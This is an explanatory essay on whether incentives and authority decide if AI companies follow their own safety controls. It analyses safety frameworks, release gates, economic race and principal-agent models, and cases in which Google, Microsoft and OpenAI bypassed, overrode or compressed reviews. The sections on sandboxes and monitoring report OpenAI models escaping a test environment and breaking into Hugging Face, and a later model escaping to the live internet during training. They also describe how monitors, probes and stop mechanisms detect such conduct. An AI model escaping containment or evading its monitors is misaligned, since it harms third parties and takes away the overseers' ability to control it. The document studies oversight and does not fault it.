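# Do incentives and authority decide whether AI companies follow their own safety controls?

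## What are internal AI safety controls, and who can enforce them?

Internal AI safety controls are the tests, rules, reviews and monitoring that a company imposes on its own development or release of AI systems. A company might test a new model's hacking ability before selling it, or require a committee's approval before launch. The best-known controls began as voluntary policies. In September 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out which safeguards a model's dangerous capabilities require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. These frameworks have served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

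Controls take time and money. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's newer safety requirements slow its releases. So a person who wants a control carried out needs both a written rule and enforcement authority, the power to delay, stop or refuse work without the consent of whoever is responsible for the deadline. Companies that write down who holds this power do so through decision rights, which specify who may start, stop, waive or restart an activity.

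### The controls, in the order a model meets them

The earliest control limits where a model can act. Developers train and test models in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep a model away from the company's other systems and the public internet. The isolation is often partial because some tasks need software packages or web pages. OpenAI described its sandboxes in a technical report on the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Before the incident, each run had its own container, an internal mirror supplied software packages, and some workloads had stricter network rules than others. For cybersecurity tests, OpenAI also switched off the filters that stop its public models from hacking, to measure the models' full ability. It now trains frontier models without live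 internet access and uses teams of its strongest models to attack the containment.

Evaluations come next. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do when testers push it, such as finding software flaws or helping a novice produce a known pathogen. Alignment evaluations look at what the model tends to do, such as whether it deceives its users or works around restrictions. Neither kind is conclusive. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, treats one round of capability testing as a lower bound, because better tools may later get more out of the same model. Scores are proxies, and the finding that a model has crossed a threshold also reflects what OpenAI calls "a holistic judgment". Evaluation therefore involves a fair amount of discretion, even though it looks like measurement from outside, and a deadline can affect how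 a company uses that discretion.

Thresholds turn those findings into obligations. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks; at "Critical" it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. On 1 September 2026, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company placed a model at Critical for the first time. It judged that Astra, if given suitable tools and access, could discover new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, with no human directing it from step to step. (OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.)

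Crossing a threshold has weaker consequences under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The policy lists four thresholds, including help with chemical or biological weapons and the automation of AI research. For each, it gives Anthropic's own plans and the stronger measures Anthropic recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic declines to commit to the stronger measures unilaterally. Crossing a threshold therefore obliges Anthropic to analyse and explain the risk, but does not by itself require it to stop work.

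The thresholds can also be hard to measure. One test for automated AI research is whether the rate of progress has doubled, plausibly in large part because of automation. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Someone has to estimate the normal gain and the actual one, then decide what caused the difference.

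The next control after thresholds is the release gate, a point that a model may not pass until it meets stated safety conditions. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal committee reviews separate reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, assesses the residual risk (what remains after the safeguards) and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. If the residual risk is acceptable, staff document why, including the foreseeable conditions under which their reasoning would no longer hold. This resembles a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a specific activity is acceptably safe. OpenAI now requires one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it reaches the public. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for an even earlier gate, which would require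 structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by reward) continues.

Anthropic publishes its main safety document, the Risk Report, every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

The last control is monitoring, with a way to escalate what it finds. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes OpenAI's layers of monitoring. Probes look for patterns in the model's internal activity, reviewer models read its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents go through whole transcripts and decide whether to call a human. During a training run in September 2026, the system flagged a model's escape to the live internet within 15 minutes, and a responder began reviewing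 the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the Hugging Face activity through the new system, which raised an alert at a point more than 30 hours before the breach. The replay is weaker evidence than the September case because OpenAI already knew what the Hugging Face incident looked like. Constantin estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% in compute overhead.

OpenAI also has a "Control Room" that halts further model output from research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to the company's account as relayed by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Even when monitoring detects a problem, someone must still decide whether to give that order. On 27 June 2026, two weeks before the Hugging Face breach, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network scanning in its research environment. Responders traced the scanning to a cybersecurity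 evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

### Who decides at OpenAI and Anthropic

At both companies, management makes ordinary decisions about releasing models, and the bodies outside management mostly oversee those decisions or hear about them afterwards.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports before release. Its members are OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company. OpenAI Leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, so the group cannot veto a launch. Its involvement may even be optional in some cases, since OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the group.

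The Safety and Security Committee, drawn from the board of the OpenAI Foundation, sits above management. OpenAI describes its role as oversight of leadership's decisions, which could mean anything from reading a summary to blocking a launch. Peters, in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*, reported in September 2024 from an OpenAI blog post that the committee would have the authority to delay launches over safety concerns. On that account, it has real enforcement authority. But it relies on company leadership for briefings on safety evaluations, so how effectively it can use that authority depends on the information it gets. The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited has a separate oversight role for European purposes.

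At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of implementing the policy, make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment that follows from it. The officer's duties include approving release decisions, reviewing major contracts and interpreting the policy where it is unclear. On paper, this is stronger than an advisory role because the officer's approval is part of the decision. But Anthropic does not state in the policy who appoints the officer or how to resolve a disagreement between the two. If the chief executive can replace the officer, the chief executive can get around the officer's veto.

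Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees with a role in the company's governance, normally receive the decision after the two executives have made it. But both must explicitly approve the Risk Report when Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger that other developers' models already pose. The strongest check therefore applies to the argument that competitive pressure makes most tempting. The Trust can also require an external review of a report and must approve the reviewer.

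Who can change the rules matters as much as who can apply them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. At OpenAI, any of several executives or the Safety Advisory Group can propose an update to the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The legal department runs the process, and material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", which is weaker than requiring its approval.

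Under Anthropic's policy, staff below these levels cannot stop a release, but they can report suspected noncompliance anonymously through a protected channel. They can choose who receives the report, and the options include an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Reports about the officer's conduct go to at least one board member, and the board receives quarterly updates on all reports, substantiated or not.

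### Five ways a control yields

A control can give way under pressure without anyone tearing up a policy. Five patterns recur, and the examples here are invented.

- Compression: staff carry out the control, but in less time or with fewer resources than its designers intended. *A team fits a four-week hacking evaluation into five days because the launch date is public.*
- Override: a reviewer objects, and someone with more authority proceeds anyway. *The safety committee recommends a delay, and the chief executive ships the model on schedule.*
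- Bypass: nobody seeks or completes a required review. *A product team gives customers an updated model without telling the review committee.*
- Unanswered warning: someone raises a concern, and nobody with authority acts on it. *An engineer reports that a sandbox leaks, and the ticket stays open until the model gets out.*
- Amendment: the company loosens the rule itself, so that conduct it once barred now complies. *A company that requires tests every three months changes the interval to a year shortly before it would miss one.*

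A company can override or amend its safety controls without breaking its own rules. OpenAI's leadership has the written right to reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and a board that properly approves an amendment has followed its procedure. A compliance review checks whether a company followed its own safety policy, not whether the model is safe. It should catch a bypass, but it will probably miss compression unless the policy sets a minimum time or effort, and it will pass an override or amendment that followed the procedure. Anthropic commissions a third-party compliance review about once a year and limits it to procedure.

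### Grading the evidence

Most of what outsiders know about these patterns comes from sources with a stake in the story. The types of evidence, roughly from strongest to weakest, are company admissions, sworn testimony, documents that reporters have seen, anonymous accounts and untested allegations.

A company's admission of a failure is good evidence that the failure happened, because the company has little reason to invent one. OpenAI's account of the on-call advice in June is one example. Anthropic's policy page (2026) includes another, from October 2024. Reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic found that it had finished a set of evaluations three days after the three-month limit, and that some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as taking the best of several attempts. An admission is weaker evidence about cause or seriousness,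 because the company also chooses how to describe the failure. For example, Anthropic itself made the assessment that its lapses posed "minimal risk".

Witnesses under oath can be punished for lying and usually face hostile questions, but memory and self-interest still shape what they say. Documents that reporters have seen date from the time of the events, but whoever leaked them chose which ones to leak. Anonymous accounts are harder to check, and several that agree are stronger evidence than one only if the sources did not get the story from each other.

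An untested allegation is a claim that no court or investigator has yet examined. For example, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. The breach of Hugging Face is an admitted fact, but the claim about culture is so far only California's allegation.

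Some reports are hard to grade because the parties dispute the basic facts. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Why failures and successes both stay out of sight

Companies hold most of the evidence about their own failures and decide when to release it. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six previously unreported incidents, one from October 2025. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had also reported incidents months after they happened. Under the disclosure framework OpenAI published the same day as its disclosures, researchers report an incident to senior safety and alignment leaders, so management still makes the first decision about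 whether it needs further investigation.

Outside assessors only partly fix this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. This applies to the four organisations that OpenAI admitted as "embedded assessors" in November 2026. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Under the terms quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, if an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo Research, one of the four, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive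 conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say publicly when OpenAI declines to attest. OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

These terms matter most for failures that leave no technical trace. An assessor with access to models and training data can find a leaking sandbox, but an executive's decision to ignore a reviewer appears only in messages and conversations, if anywhere.

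When a safety control works, the public often doesn't hear about it. If a reviewer asks for another week of testing and gets it, the model ships a week later and journalists have nothing to report. The reviewer has no grievance to take to a reporter or a court, and the company may not want competitors to know that an unreleased model had problems. The successes that do become public tend to be large, or to come when a company wants credit for caution, as when OpenAI announced after the Hugging Face breach that it was holding back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. People outside the companies therefore can't work out how often controls hold under pressure, because the public record has no reliable count of failures and almost no count of successes.

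## Why would a company break its own safety rules?

In the simplest economic explanation, a company breaks its own safety rule because following it costs more than the company expects to lose by breaking it. A release decision with invented numbers shows how this works.

A developer has a model ready to sell, but its own policy calls for two more weeks of testing. If it ships now, the model might cause $2 billion of harm. Testing would cut the chance of that harm by 2 percentage points, which reduces expected harm by $40 million (2% of $2 billion). Each week of delay costs the company $15 million, so two weeks cost $30 million. Counting the effects on everyone, waiting is the better choice.

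The company's own calculation gives a different result because it would bear only part of the harm. Suppose it would bear a quarter, through lawsuits and lost customers, and other people would bear the rest. Holding back the release would then save the company $10 million but cost it $30 million, so it ships and expects to be $20 million better off.

Nobody in this story is reckless or bad at arithmetic. The company would hold by its own choice if it bore more than three quarters of the harm, if delay cost less than $5 million a week, or if testing cut the risk by more than 6 points. (The comparison also treats the company's $30 million as a loss to society. Some of it may be sales that go to a rival, which makes holding look better still. Customers who wait two weeks for a useful product lose something too, which pulls the other way.)

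### Adding a veto

If the company gives a safety officer a veto, the chief executive can still get round it, for instance by replacing the officer, but doing so has consequences such as resignations, leaks to the press or a fight with the board. The veto holds only if those consequences would cost more than the $20 million the company gains by shipping. The officer's authority therefore depends on how much it would cost to override the veto, and the officer's job title is a poor guide to that amount.

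The table changes one input at a time and compares a weak veto, which costs $15 million to overrule, with a strong one, which costs $50 million.

| What changes | Holding saves the company | Holding costs the company | No veto | Weak veto | Strong veto |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | $10m | $30m | ships | ships | holds |
| Company bears half the harm | $20m | $30m | ships | holds | holds |
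| Company bears 80% of the harm | $32m | $30m | holds | holds | holds |
| Delay costs $4m a week | $10m | $8m | holds | holds | holds |
| Delay costs $60m a week | $10m | $120m | ships | ships | ships |

Authority decides the outcome in the original case. When the company bears 80% of the harm, or delay costs little, incentives are enough to stop the release without the veto. When it bears half the harm, neither the extra liability nor the weak veto would stop the release alone, but together they do. If delay costs $60 million a week, neither veto stops the release. Holding the release might not even be better for society at that price, unless more than $80 million of the lost sales go to a rival.

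A veto can also fail without anyone overruling it, if the officer doesn't know about the risk or has a bonus that depends on the launch. A strong veto, on the other hand, can cause excessive delay. An officer who takes the blame for accidents but not for delays could insist on the full two weeks to avoid $1 million of expected harm, and the chief executive would still find it cheaper to give in.

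In practice, a company can also shorten the test. Suppose three days of testing would achieve four fifths of the full test's risk reduction. Those three days save the company $8 million and cost it about $6.4 million, so it runs them without any pressure. The other eleven days would cost $23.6 million and avoid only $8 million of harm in total, so the public has little reason to want them. Shortening a test is therefore sometimes harmless, but only if someone knows how much of the risk the short test catches, which is hard to know before running the long one.

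### When safety pays for itself

The most disputable number in the example is the quarter of the harm that the company bears. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, set out the standard case that companies bear much more. Customers who can recognise a safer product will pay more for it. An accident damages the company's reputation and can bring lawsuits and burdensome regulation. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years should therefore count much of the harm as its own. Drug companies also gain from launching early, yet they do not race each other to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and the market have together raised the minimum level of safety.

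Companies also have motives besides profit, because many of the people in them care what their products do. Askell and colleagues mostly analyse a company motivated only by profit, but they treat this as a worst case that they don't find plausible, and they warn that talking about companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

Still, Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, doubted that these incentives were strong enough for AI. Buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and its developer may not be able to either. Much of the harm would fall on people who neither made nor bought the model. If progress came in sudden jumps, the advantage of being first could outweigh any later penalty from customers or courts.

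Liability also has a limit, because a company can't pay out more than it has. Suppose the developer in the example could pay at most $500 million, a quarter of the $2 billion harm. If the possible harm were $20 billion instead, the two-week hold would avoid $400 million in expected harm but still save the company only $10 million, so the company would still ship. Economists call a firm that can't pay for all the harm it causes "judgment-proof". Once the possible harm is very large, making it ten times worse may add nothing to the company's financial reason to prevent it.

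Trout (2025) similarly argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that markets and liability together work fairly well for small risks and for accidents that hurt a company's own customers, but badly for catastrophes that hurt outsiders. Trout works for an AI insurance company and suggests compulsory insurance as one remedy, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but the limit on liability can be established without relying on him.

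Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted by topic 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about better ways of training models on human feedback, which also makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to offend users. None was about controlling a model that might be working against its developer. This is weak evidence that companies invest in safety where it improves the product, because companies keep some research private, some topics were newer than others, and choosing a research topic is very different from deciding to delay a launch.

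If safety makes financial sense mainly because it keeps customers and avoids lawsuits, companies should follow their controls most reliably where a failure would be visible and traceable to them, and least reliably where outsiders would bear the harm. If companies repeatedly accepted expensive delays over risks that customers would never notice, that would be evidence against this purely financial explanation and would support the point about the people inside the company.

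### What makes delay expensive

The other disputable number, $15 million a week, depends a lot on competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of a race in which caution reduces speed.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but cutting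 corners on safety can decide it when μ is small.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so the cut gains it εse/μ. The cut also adds to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, and that happens at

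s = μ/(en)

as long as μ is less than en. Otherwise they choose complete safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

With μ and enmity (e) both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80%. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five.

More information makes the race more dangerous than total ignorance does, a result that Armstrong and colleagues themselves call surprising. Take two teams with μ = 2 and e = 1. If they know nothing about capabilities, their formulas give no risk of disaster. If each team knows its own capability, the risk is 33%, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. If both know everything, it is 42%. In that last case the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1,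 so a narrow lead means few precautions. (The order of the last two cases can reverse when both enmity and μ are low.)

Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a weak team that cuts corners is then less likely to win. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%.

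The model leaves out customers, courts and everything else that might make safety profitable, and it assumes the race has a single finish line. Askell and colleagues point out that AI companies may be in a race that never ends, and that latecomers sometimes do better than pioneers because they can learn from the leader's research. Companies that compete repeatedly can also reward each other for restraint. In Askell and colleagues' version, each company's choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to test properly. To use invented payoffs again, suppose each company gets 10 if both test and 4 if neither does, while a company that skips tests when its rival runs them gets 12 and the rival gets 0. Skipping is then better whatever the other company does. But if lost customers or fines cut the 12 to 8, testing is better for any company that is more than two thirds sure its rival will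 test too.

AI companies know a lot about each other's released models and much less about the unreleased ones, so they fall between the information cases in the race model. If the model is roughly right, companies should cut controls when a rival is close and keep them when they have a comfortable lead. It would count against the model if companies with no close rival rushed their tests as often as those with one.

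### What staff gain by cutting corners

So far this section has treated the company as a single decision-maker, but the people who run the tests have their own pay and careers to think about. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), an economics paper, examines what happens when an employee has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. Its main example is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill basic skills, and one teacher in South Carolina had given her pupils the answers.

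Careful testing is harder to measure than meeting a launch date, because a thorough evaluation that finds no problems looks much like a careless one that finds none.

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people on a fixed wage will willingly do a certain amount of work and divide that time as their employer asks. An engineer might spend 25 hours a week on the launch and 15 on safety tests. If the company then adds a bonus for launching early, each hour she moves from testing to the launch earns her more without adding to her work, so in the model she moves all 15. If the unmeasured work, here the testing, is essential to the result, the best contract has no bonus, even for someone who doesn't mind financial risk.

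Where the tasks compete only partly for the same effort, a small bonus may still make sense. Its size depends mainly on

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂).

Here B₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured one. The fraction shows how strongly the tasks compete, and is zero if they don't. Suppose it is one half and B₁ is 10. If extra safety work is worth 12, the expression equals 4 and some launch bonus is justified. If safety work is worth 24, the expression is −2, and the company would ideally penalise speed. (Holmstrom and Milgrom then scale the result down for the risk that an uncertain bonus puts on the employee.)

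Holmstrom and Milgrom analyse two other remedies that apply directly to safety controls. First, an employer can remove the tempting alternative instead of rewarding the neglected task. They see the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a reasonable response to work that is hard to measure. A release gate works this way, because the company can't easily pay people for careful testing and so forbids them to launch without it. Second, the employer can give the hard-to-measure tasks to one person, with weaker bonuses, and the easily measured tasks to another. This supports having a separate safety team whose pay doesn't depend on launches. But Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can split up work. An engineer training a model makes small choices all day about how careful to be, and the company can't assign all of those choices to someone else.

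If this theory is right, staff whose pay or promotion depends on shipping should be the most likely to cut testing short, even in companies that would gain from delaying the release. The theory would explain little about AI companies if teams with and without launch bonuses protected their testing time equally well.

### Who really decides

A separate safety team still needs someone to act on what it finds. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Who has real authority depends on who has the information. In their model, a boss and a subordinate both look into possible projects. If the boss learns enough to choose well, she picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate does, she approves his proposal, because their interests partly overlap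 and a blind choice could be worse.

If the boss is well informed 30% of the time and the subordinate 80% of the time, the boss decides in 30% of cases. The subordinate decides in 56% (80% of the remaining 70%), despite having no formal authority. In the other 14%, neither knows enough and nothing goes ahead.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is exposed to this problem because it depends on management for its briefings. But the same kind of dependence can also help safety staff. An evaluation team with no veto may have a lot of influence if nobody else understands the model and the chief executive trusts the team's judgment.

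Time pressure shifts more real authority from bosses to subordinates. Aghion and Tirole describe a product that will soon be obsolete, so each day the boss spends checking means a day of lost sales. The more urgent the decision, the less she checks, and if she trusts the subordinate enough, she doesn't check at all. They also suggest, without proving it, that a subordinate with a project the boss would dislike might submit it late to leave her less time to check it. Overload has a similar effect, since a committee that reviews more models can learn less about each.

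Close supervision also gives subordinates less reason to find things out, because they expect the boss to make her own choice. Safety testers who expect management to override them will probably look less hard for problems, and a company that often overrides warnings may receive fewer of them. Subordinates whose aims differ sharply from the boss's also have a reason to withhold information that would help her check their work. Letting subordinates decide solves both problems, but then the boss has to accept choices she dislikes.

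The veto in the release example resembles an arrangement that Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. The subordinate decides, and the boss can reverse him at a cost, so she does it only when the stakes are higher than that cost. If overruling a veto costs a company $50 million, the company would accept the veto in any number of disputes worth $5 million or $20 million, then overrule it in the first one worth $110 million. So a long record of successful vetoes over minor releases is weak evidence that a veto would hold for the next major one.

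If this theory is right, overrides will be most common for the most valuable launches, and hurried approvals will be most common when reviewers know little about the model. It would be evidence against the theory if a poorly informed committee stopped a major launch, or if a chief executive fought the safety officer over minor issues.

### Telling the explanations apart

All of these theories predict that companies will sometimes rush a test before a big launch, so a rushed test on its own doesn't favour any of them. The surrounding details are more useful. A launch date that moved after a rival's announcement points to the race. Staff who skipped tests against management's wishes point to pay and promotion. If the reviewers approved a model after seeing an incomplete file the night before, they probably lacked real authority, even if the policy said they could stop the release.

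A company can also underinvest in safety without meaning to, because it doesn't foresee the consequences, as Askell and colleagues note. For example, staff may cut a test short because they believe the model is safe. Their low estimate of the risk is more believable if they wrote it down before anyone set the launch date.

The effects of incentives and authority can be easier to separate in cases where a company held back a release than in cases where it broke its safety rules. If releasing would have lost the company more than waiting, incentives alone can explain the delay, even if someone vetoed the release. Delays are more informative when they cost the company a lot and releasing carried little legal or commercial danger. In those cases, it matters whether the chief executive wanted to release and someone stopped it, or whether the people in charge chose to wait.

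## What has happened when safety testing met a launch date?

Most of the documented conflicts between safety controls and product launches involve OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, and date from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI appears most often, partly because several of its former leaders testified in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competing AI company. The larger number of cases is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI follows its own rules less often than its competitors do.

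| Launch | Control | Pressure to launch | Who could have stopped it | How the control yielded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Joint Microsoft–OpenAI safety board | Unclear | The joint board, on paper | Bypass |
| Google's Bard, March 2023 | Risk evaluation by an internal team | Competition from ChatGPT | The team's head and senior leaders | Override |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Joint safety board | Unclear | OpenAI executives and the joint board | Attempted bypass, outcome disputed |
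| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Tests for catastrophic risks | A date set by OpenAI's leaders | OpenAI's leaders | Compression |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Published safety report | Competition, according to critics | Google's leaders | Bypass of publication |
| OpenAI's o3, April 2025 | Internal and outside testing | Competition, according to a tester | OpenAI's leaders | Compression |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Expert testers' judgment | No known deadline | OpenAI's leaders | Override |

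### Google's Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A month later, Google's senior leaders declared a competitive "code red" and changed their appetite for risk, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in HR Reporter's *Google workers question ethics of Bard chatbot*. Jen Gennai, Google's AI governance lead, then told the responsible innovation group, which assessed new products for possible harm, that it might have to make compromises to speed up the launch of Google's chatbot, Bard. For example, Google could release Bard even though parts of it had missed some quality thresholds.

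Other reviews sped up as well. In *Google's 'Wartime' Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture*, Victor describes managers telling staff to work at "Bard speed". Legal reviews of new features could finish in a day, and a feature that might once have taken a quarter to prepare took a week. Some staff found this invigorating, but others had serious doubts about the product. Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard* reports that in February 2023 almost 7,000 people saw an internal message that called Bard "worse than useless" and asked Google not to launch it.

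In March, two reviewers on Gennai's team recommended blocking Bard's release. Two people familiar with the process told the *New York Times*, in a report that Communications Today republished, that Gennai removed the recommendation from the document and played down the severity of the risks. Gennai replied that Bard was an experiment, so it was not the reviewers' job to say whether it should go ahead. She also said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks the reviewers had missed. Windows Central quotes a further explanation that a group of senior leaders had approved "a limited experimental launch" with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

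The evidence for the override is fairly good. The claims about the deleted recommendation come from anonymous sources, but Gennai conceded in her reply that she changed the document and disputed only the effect of the changes. It is less clear whether the launch was a mistake. A limited release with guardrails may have dealt with some of the reviewers' concerns, and the reviewers may have judged Bard too harshly.

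Gennai's defence also reveals a weakness in the control. If reviewers could not advise against an experiment, whoever decided to call Bard an experiment also decided how much power its reviewers had. One employee told Bloomberg that Google's leaders thought the public might forgive the failings of products with that label. On this account, the label made a bad launch less damaging to Google while weakening the review that might have prevented one.

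Deleting the recommendation matters even if Gennai had the right to reject it. Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority suggests that a reviewer without a veto can still influence executives who read the objection. Editing the document removes that influence unless the executives hear about the objection some other way.

The timing supports the race explanation, since Google loosened its standards within weeks of a competitor's success. But the people who wanted to wait also had no power to insist on waiting. 9to5Google relays Bloomberg's report that managers told AI ethics staff not to obstruct or try to kill generative AI tools. Google responded that it was still investing in the teams that apply its AI principles.

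### A safety board that two companies shared

OpenAI built its models on Microsoft's computers and Microsoft used the models in its own products, so the two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before release. Microsoft (2023) says the board's procedures date from 2021 and describes capability thresholds that trigger a review before a model is first released or later used in other products. In principle this was a strong check on releases, because each company could object to the other's launch.

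Microsoft nevertheless tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's clearance. Madhyamam reported that OpenAI had advised against the test. Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw first told the *New York Times* that the tests did not use GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they did. The confirmation is strong evidence that the tests used GPT-4, because it contradicted Microsoft's own earlier denial. The claim that the board had not approved the test comes mainly from people who worked at OpenAI or sat on OpenAI's board.

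Microsoft bypassed the board, which could only object because Microsoft already had the model and a search engine to put it in. OpenAI was also in a poor position to punish a partner that supplied its computing power. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI separately warned Microsoft about the risks of adding a GPT-4 chatbot to Bing. Microsoft went ahead with that launch too.

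Madhyamam reports that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about the India test at the time. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against the test, unless the advice came from more junior staff. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI board member, heard about the test informally after a board meeting in which chief executive Sam Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the episode was "kind of completely ignored".

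The board had also received wrong information about what the joint committee had approved. In the winter of 2022, Altman told directors that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey. Another director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one. Directors who trusted the briefing would have believed that the control was working when two of the enhancements had not been approved, though this does not prove that OpenAI launched those two without permission.

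The dispute with the best testimony concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, testified that Altman had wrongly told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. McCauley also testified that Altman had been dishonest about the launch of GPT-4 Turbo and what the legal department had said, according to a trial report that SarkariForms republished.

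Murati had checked the claim with Jason Kwon, OpenAI's general counsel, who replied on Slack that he was confused about where Altman had got that impression. An OpenAI representative later called the matter "not a big deal".

The testimony supports the claim that there was an attempt to bypass the review, but it remains an allegation that the model actually skipped it. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that it did, and that Altman had falsely told others they did not need a review. David Schizer, an expert witness on nonprofit organisations, said that a board could not accept such conduct. But Piedmont Exedra explains that Schizer was assuming Molo's facts were true, so his answer adds no evidence about what happened.

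The witnesses also had their own interests. Murati now runs another AI company, but she testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive, which makes a simple grudge less likely. McCauley was one of the directors who fired him. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication with its members. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with Musk, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

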